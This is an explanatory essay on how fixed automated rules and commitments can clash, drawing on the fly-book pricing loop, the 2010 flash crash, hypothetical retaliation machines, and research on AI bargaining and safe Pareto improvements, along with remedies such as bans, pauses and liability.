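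Rules can also clash when both sides have the same goal and nobody is bargaining. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment with two versions of the language model GPT-3.5 acting as drivers. The researchers trained one to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to pull over to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path for an ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

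### The $23 million book

When a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91 (Eisen, 2011, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*).

The sellers of the new copies, profnath and bordeebook, both seem to have used pricing programs. Profnath charged 0.9983 times bordeebook's price, and bordeebook charged about 1.2706 times profnath's. Either rule could make sense on its own. Profnath was slightly undercutting its only competitor, and bordeebook may have expected customers to pay more for a seller they trusted. But once both programs had updated, the price had changed by a factor of

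0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268

so it rose by about 27% a round. When Eisen's laboratory found the book, bordeebook's copy cost about $2.2 million. Ten rounds would take it to the peak of $23,698,655.93, which it reached on 18 April 2011. Starting from $50, the same rules would have needed about 55 rounds. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2011), profnath then noticed the price and stepped in.

With any two percentage rules, prices keep rising if the percentages multiply to more than one and keep falling if they multiply to less. If both firms in Brown and MacKay's example had used the 92% rule, prices would have fallen by about 15% a round. An owner therefore can't tell whether her rule is safe without knowing the other firm's rule.

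This kind of loop is easy to break because one side can do it alone. If profnath's program had never charged more than $100, bordeebook's would have stopped at about $127. Incompatible commitments are harder to prevent because a negotiator who limits her demands may get a smaller share.

### Five seconds in Chicago

On 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. The staffs of two American market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published the official account of this "flash crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

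A fund manager had set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought at first, then sold heavily and began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund manager's program sell faster.

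The program's sales keep growing if each contract it sells leads to more than about 11 contracts of trading in the next minute. The program then sells 9% of that trading, which is more than one contract. Much of the trading volume here came from traders trying to get rid of the same contracts, although high volume usually means there are plenty of buyers.

At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. According to the official account, quoted by Mother Jones (2010), selling pressure eased, buyers showed more interest, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. The program that had been selling continued to sell until 2:51, by which time the market was rising, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

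The pause seems to have worked without anyone finding or correcting the faulty rule. It's only one case, and prices might have recovered anyway, but the recovery began so soon after the pause that coincidence seems unlikely. The pause also covered only one market, and a second shortage of buyers, in individual shares, began at about 2:45.

The booksellers and the fund manager had each automated a routine task. None of them was trying to make a rival back down by showing it a rule they couldn't change, so their losses are evidence of how fixed rules can interact, but not of whether such a commitment deters rivals.

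### One error and two machines

Suppose two states each have a retaliation machine with a 5% chance of misfiring in a crisis. In the challenge game, when one machine misfires, its owner loses 20 and the other state loses 10. The other state's machine then detects an attack and retaliates, so its owner loses 20 and the first state loses 10. Each state has lost 30 in total. If the machines make errors independently, there is a 9.75% chance that at least one misfires, so each state loses 2.9 on average.

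If both machines rely on the same faulty data, they misfire together. This halves the average loss to 1.5, because a misfire by either machine would have set off the other anyway, and there is now one chance of a misfire instead of two.

A shared error does more damage when each side relies on the other as a check. Suppose each side's system is wrong one time in 20 and fires only if the other side's system also reports an attack. If their errors are independent, both are wrong one time in 400. If they make the same errors, both are wrong one time in 20, so the check adds no protection.

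Markets have a similar weakness. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that trading programs with similar strategies may all sell at once in response to the same signal, and that this could get much worse if a few AI models make decisions for a vast number of agents. Using different models reduces this danger, but the driving experiment shows that systems trained differently may follow rules that clash.

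### What AI researchers claim

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that AI agents could make commitments that people can't. For example, an AI system could commit to erasing private information, whereas a person can't reliably forget a secret. The same ability could help criminals. Victims of ransomware, software that locks their files until they pay, would have more reason to pay if the attacker could commit to restoring the files.

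The report's experimental evidence is mostly about problems other than commitment. In one test it cites, 15 language models had to share fisheries, pastures and the right to pollute without exhausting them, and even the most advanced managed this only 54% of the time. Its case study of commitment is historical, covering Perimeter and the 2003 missile-defence accident. It calls Perimeter automatic and largely irrevocable, although people still take part in the launch in Blair's and Hoffman's accounts. It also says that agents that can commit themselves are not yet widespread.

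In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Iason Gabriel and colleagues expect an arms race over commitments, because an assistant that can bind itself more credibly is more likely to get its way. This argument is also based on game theory rather than experiments.

Anthony DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes AIs that choose programs whose demands depend on the other side's program. An AI might refuse to learn what its opponent has committed to, so that the opponent gains nothing by committing first. If both do this, they may lock in incompatible demands. The model uses no data and assumes that every commitment is fully credible.

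That assumption may be wrong. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, also written for the centre, suggests that advanced AIs could be as hard to interpret as human brains. People evolved to cooperate, so they might even be better than separately trained AIs at making credible promises. A much more powerful system could check the AIs' intentions, but running it might cost more than the resulting agreements were worth.

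The centre has only begun to collect evidence. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on whether current models are willing to make commitments that unwisely rule out a class of agreements the centre wants to promote, and says a lack of staff time is holding back the work.

### Making conflict cheaper without changing the bargain

The agreements the centre wants to promote are called safe Pareto improvements. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces them with an example in which two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each country's parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or yield it. If both commissions demand it, the countries' armies fight.

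| Payoffs of Country A and Country B | B demands | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands** | −3 and −3 | 2 and 0 |
| **A yields** | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 |

The parliaments can't agree on who should get the desert, and they don't know what the commissions will do, but they can agree to give the commissions new instructions. Neither commission may raise an army, and both must treat conflicting demands as if the outcome were still worth −3. If both then demand the desert, there is no war, and each country actually gets 1.

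The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. The only difference is that a harmless dispute replaces the war. The improvement is "safe" because neither country is worse off, whatever the commissions would have done. If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, the original game leads to war in one case out of 16, and each country's expected payoff is 0.75. The new instructions raise that payoff to 1.

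The commissions have to treat the dispute as a war because less harmful conflict can otherwise encourage tougher demands. When a firm negotiator insisted on 70, the two negotiators dividing 100 units failed to agree 16% of the time, and each side expected 42 units. Suppose failed talks go to an arbitrator, whose fees leave each side with 30. If the negotiators take this into account, each does better by being firm unless the other is certain to be firm too. Both are then firm, and each side gets 30. If their owners instead make them treat arbitration as worth nothing, they are firm only 40% of the time, as before, and each side expects 46.8.

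Either country could gain by cheating. If one disarmed and the other secretly kept its army, the armed country would get 5 and the other would lose 5, though an army is hard to hide. To prevent this, each parliament makes its instructions depend on the other giving matching ones, and both must publish their instructions and have no way to change them. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on promises that the other side can check afterwards.

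Cheating would be harder to detect if a parliament disarmed but privately told its commission that a clash was harmless. That commission would always demand the desert. If the other country's commission still demanded it only a quarter of the time, the cheating country would average 1.75 and the honest one 0.25. A single demand would not prove cheating, because honest commissions sometimes make demands too. But an honest commission would demand the desert in five consecutive disputes only about once in a thousand times, so repeated cheating would become easier to detect.

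The Center on Long-Term Risk lists other reasons why a party might refuse: it may expect its opponent to bargain harder once conflict costs less, or the two sides may insist on different improvements. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that "renegotiate" when their original demands would clash. According to the centre, this work gives conditions under which each side would choose to take part and no side would end up worse off than if it had conceded completely. But each side must be able to verify what the other's program would have done in different circumstances, which is much harder than checking whether it has an army.

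Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, find that such agreements are possible in many more games if the players can also pay each other. In an example based on the game of chicken, the players agree to draw lots if neither backs down, so they sometimes both swerve instead of crashing. This reduces each side's average loss in that case from 9 to 2, and payments improve the other outcomes to match. They tested the method on randomly generated games rather than with real negotiators, so the results measure how often an agreement exists but not how often anyone would accept it.

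### Banning automatic triggers

Two states could also agree not to build retaliation machines. Suppose each state can challenge the other once a year, gaining 5 if the other concedes, and each machine has a 5% chance of misfiring a year.

| Average payoffs of State A and State B | B has no machine | B has a machine |
|---|---|---|
| **A has no machine** | 0 and 0 | −5.5 and 4 |
| **A has a machine** | 4 and −5.5 | −2.9 and −2.9 |

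Each state would like to be the only one with a machine, but both do better if neither has one than if both do. A ban would help both, but a state that broke it would gain 4 a year until the other responded. If the other state took a year to build its own machine, the cheat would gain 4 and then lose 2.9 every year, so during the third year it would become worse off overall than if it had kept to the ban. If the response took three years, the cheat would gain 12 and stay better off overall for more than four years after that.

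A state can deter a challenge only with a machine the other side knows about, so it has to reveal the machine and thereby expose its own violation. But it could build the machine in secret and announce it only in a crisis, when the other side had no time to respond. A state that wants to be able to retaliate even after its leaders are killed, as the Soviet Union did, may also see a benefit in a machine it never reveals. Existing pledges to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches are vulnerable to both kinds of cheating.

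Better monitoring doesn't always help at first. The newsletter Import AI (2026) summarises a model of firms racing to develop dangerous AI. The firms race to disaster when trust is low. With intermediate trust, better detection can make an agreement to stop early harder to sustain, because each firm would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop first. Stopping becomes self-enforcing only when detection is fast enough. States with retaliation machines might hesitate for the same reason, although the model isn't about them. Transparency also carries a risk that a ban can't remove, because it can make aggressive commitments more credible as well as cooperative ones, as the Center on Long-Term Risk notes in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*.

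### Pauses that neither side can skip

During the flash crash, the exchange paused E-mini trading for everyone, so no trader could gain in that market by ignoring the pause. Amazon could do something similar by holding any price that had doubled within a few updates until the seller confirmed it. The fly book's price rose 27% a round, so this rule would have held the price after three rounds. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that regulators could require pauses in safety-critical systems, or make systems return to an earlier strategy when their behaviour crosses a set threshold.

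Two armies have no exchange to impose a pause on them, but each could program its machines to wait an hour before responding to a strike, so that the other side could explain a misfire. If the side that was struck accepted the explanation and cancelled its response, the side whose machines acted on a false alarm would lose 20 and the other side 10, instead of 30 each.

A state could exploit the pause by attacking on purpose, calling the attack a mistake and attacking again within the hour. The victim would see the second strike immediately, and the machines could be programmed to end the pause if one came. But neither side could check in advance whether the other's software contained a pause. An attacker could also stop after one strike and hope that its excuse worked. The pause is therefore riskier the more damage a single strike can do, and most dangerous where one strike could destroy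 the victim's ability to respond.

### Making owners pay for the damage

Liability is hard to assign when two rules cause harm only in combination, as with the fly book. Suppose two firms' trading programs together have a 10% chance of causing losses of 100 to other people, and either firm could prevent this with a safeguard that costs 6. The expected damage is 10, so the safeguard is worth having. If a court would split the damages equally, each firm expects to pay 5, which is less than the safeguard costs, so neither buys it. If each firm had to pay for the whole loss, each would expect to pay 10, and at least one would have reason to buy the safeguard.

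A firm could escape liability by hiding that it owned the program, or by running it through a company with too little money to pay damages. A court would need reliable records of what each program did and for whom. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* proposes giving every agent a unique identifier, mainly so that agents can build reputations. Identifiers would also help a victim find the owner, but not recover money from an owner with no assets.

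Liability could also discourage states from building unreliable machines, if anyone could enforce it. In the challenge game, an owner who had to compensate the other state for a misfire would lose 30 instead of 20, so the machine would be worth having only if its chance of misfiring were below about 17%, rather than 25%. Liability wouldn't weaken the threat as long as the owner didn't have to pay for retaliating against a real attack. But each side would have a reason to lie about whether an attack was real, and a state with nuclear weapons could refuse to pay.

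Liability would also do little about two AI negotiators that each insist on 70 out of 100 units. The owners already bear the whole loss if the talks fail, and each still chose to be firm because the other might give in.
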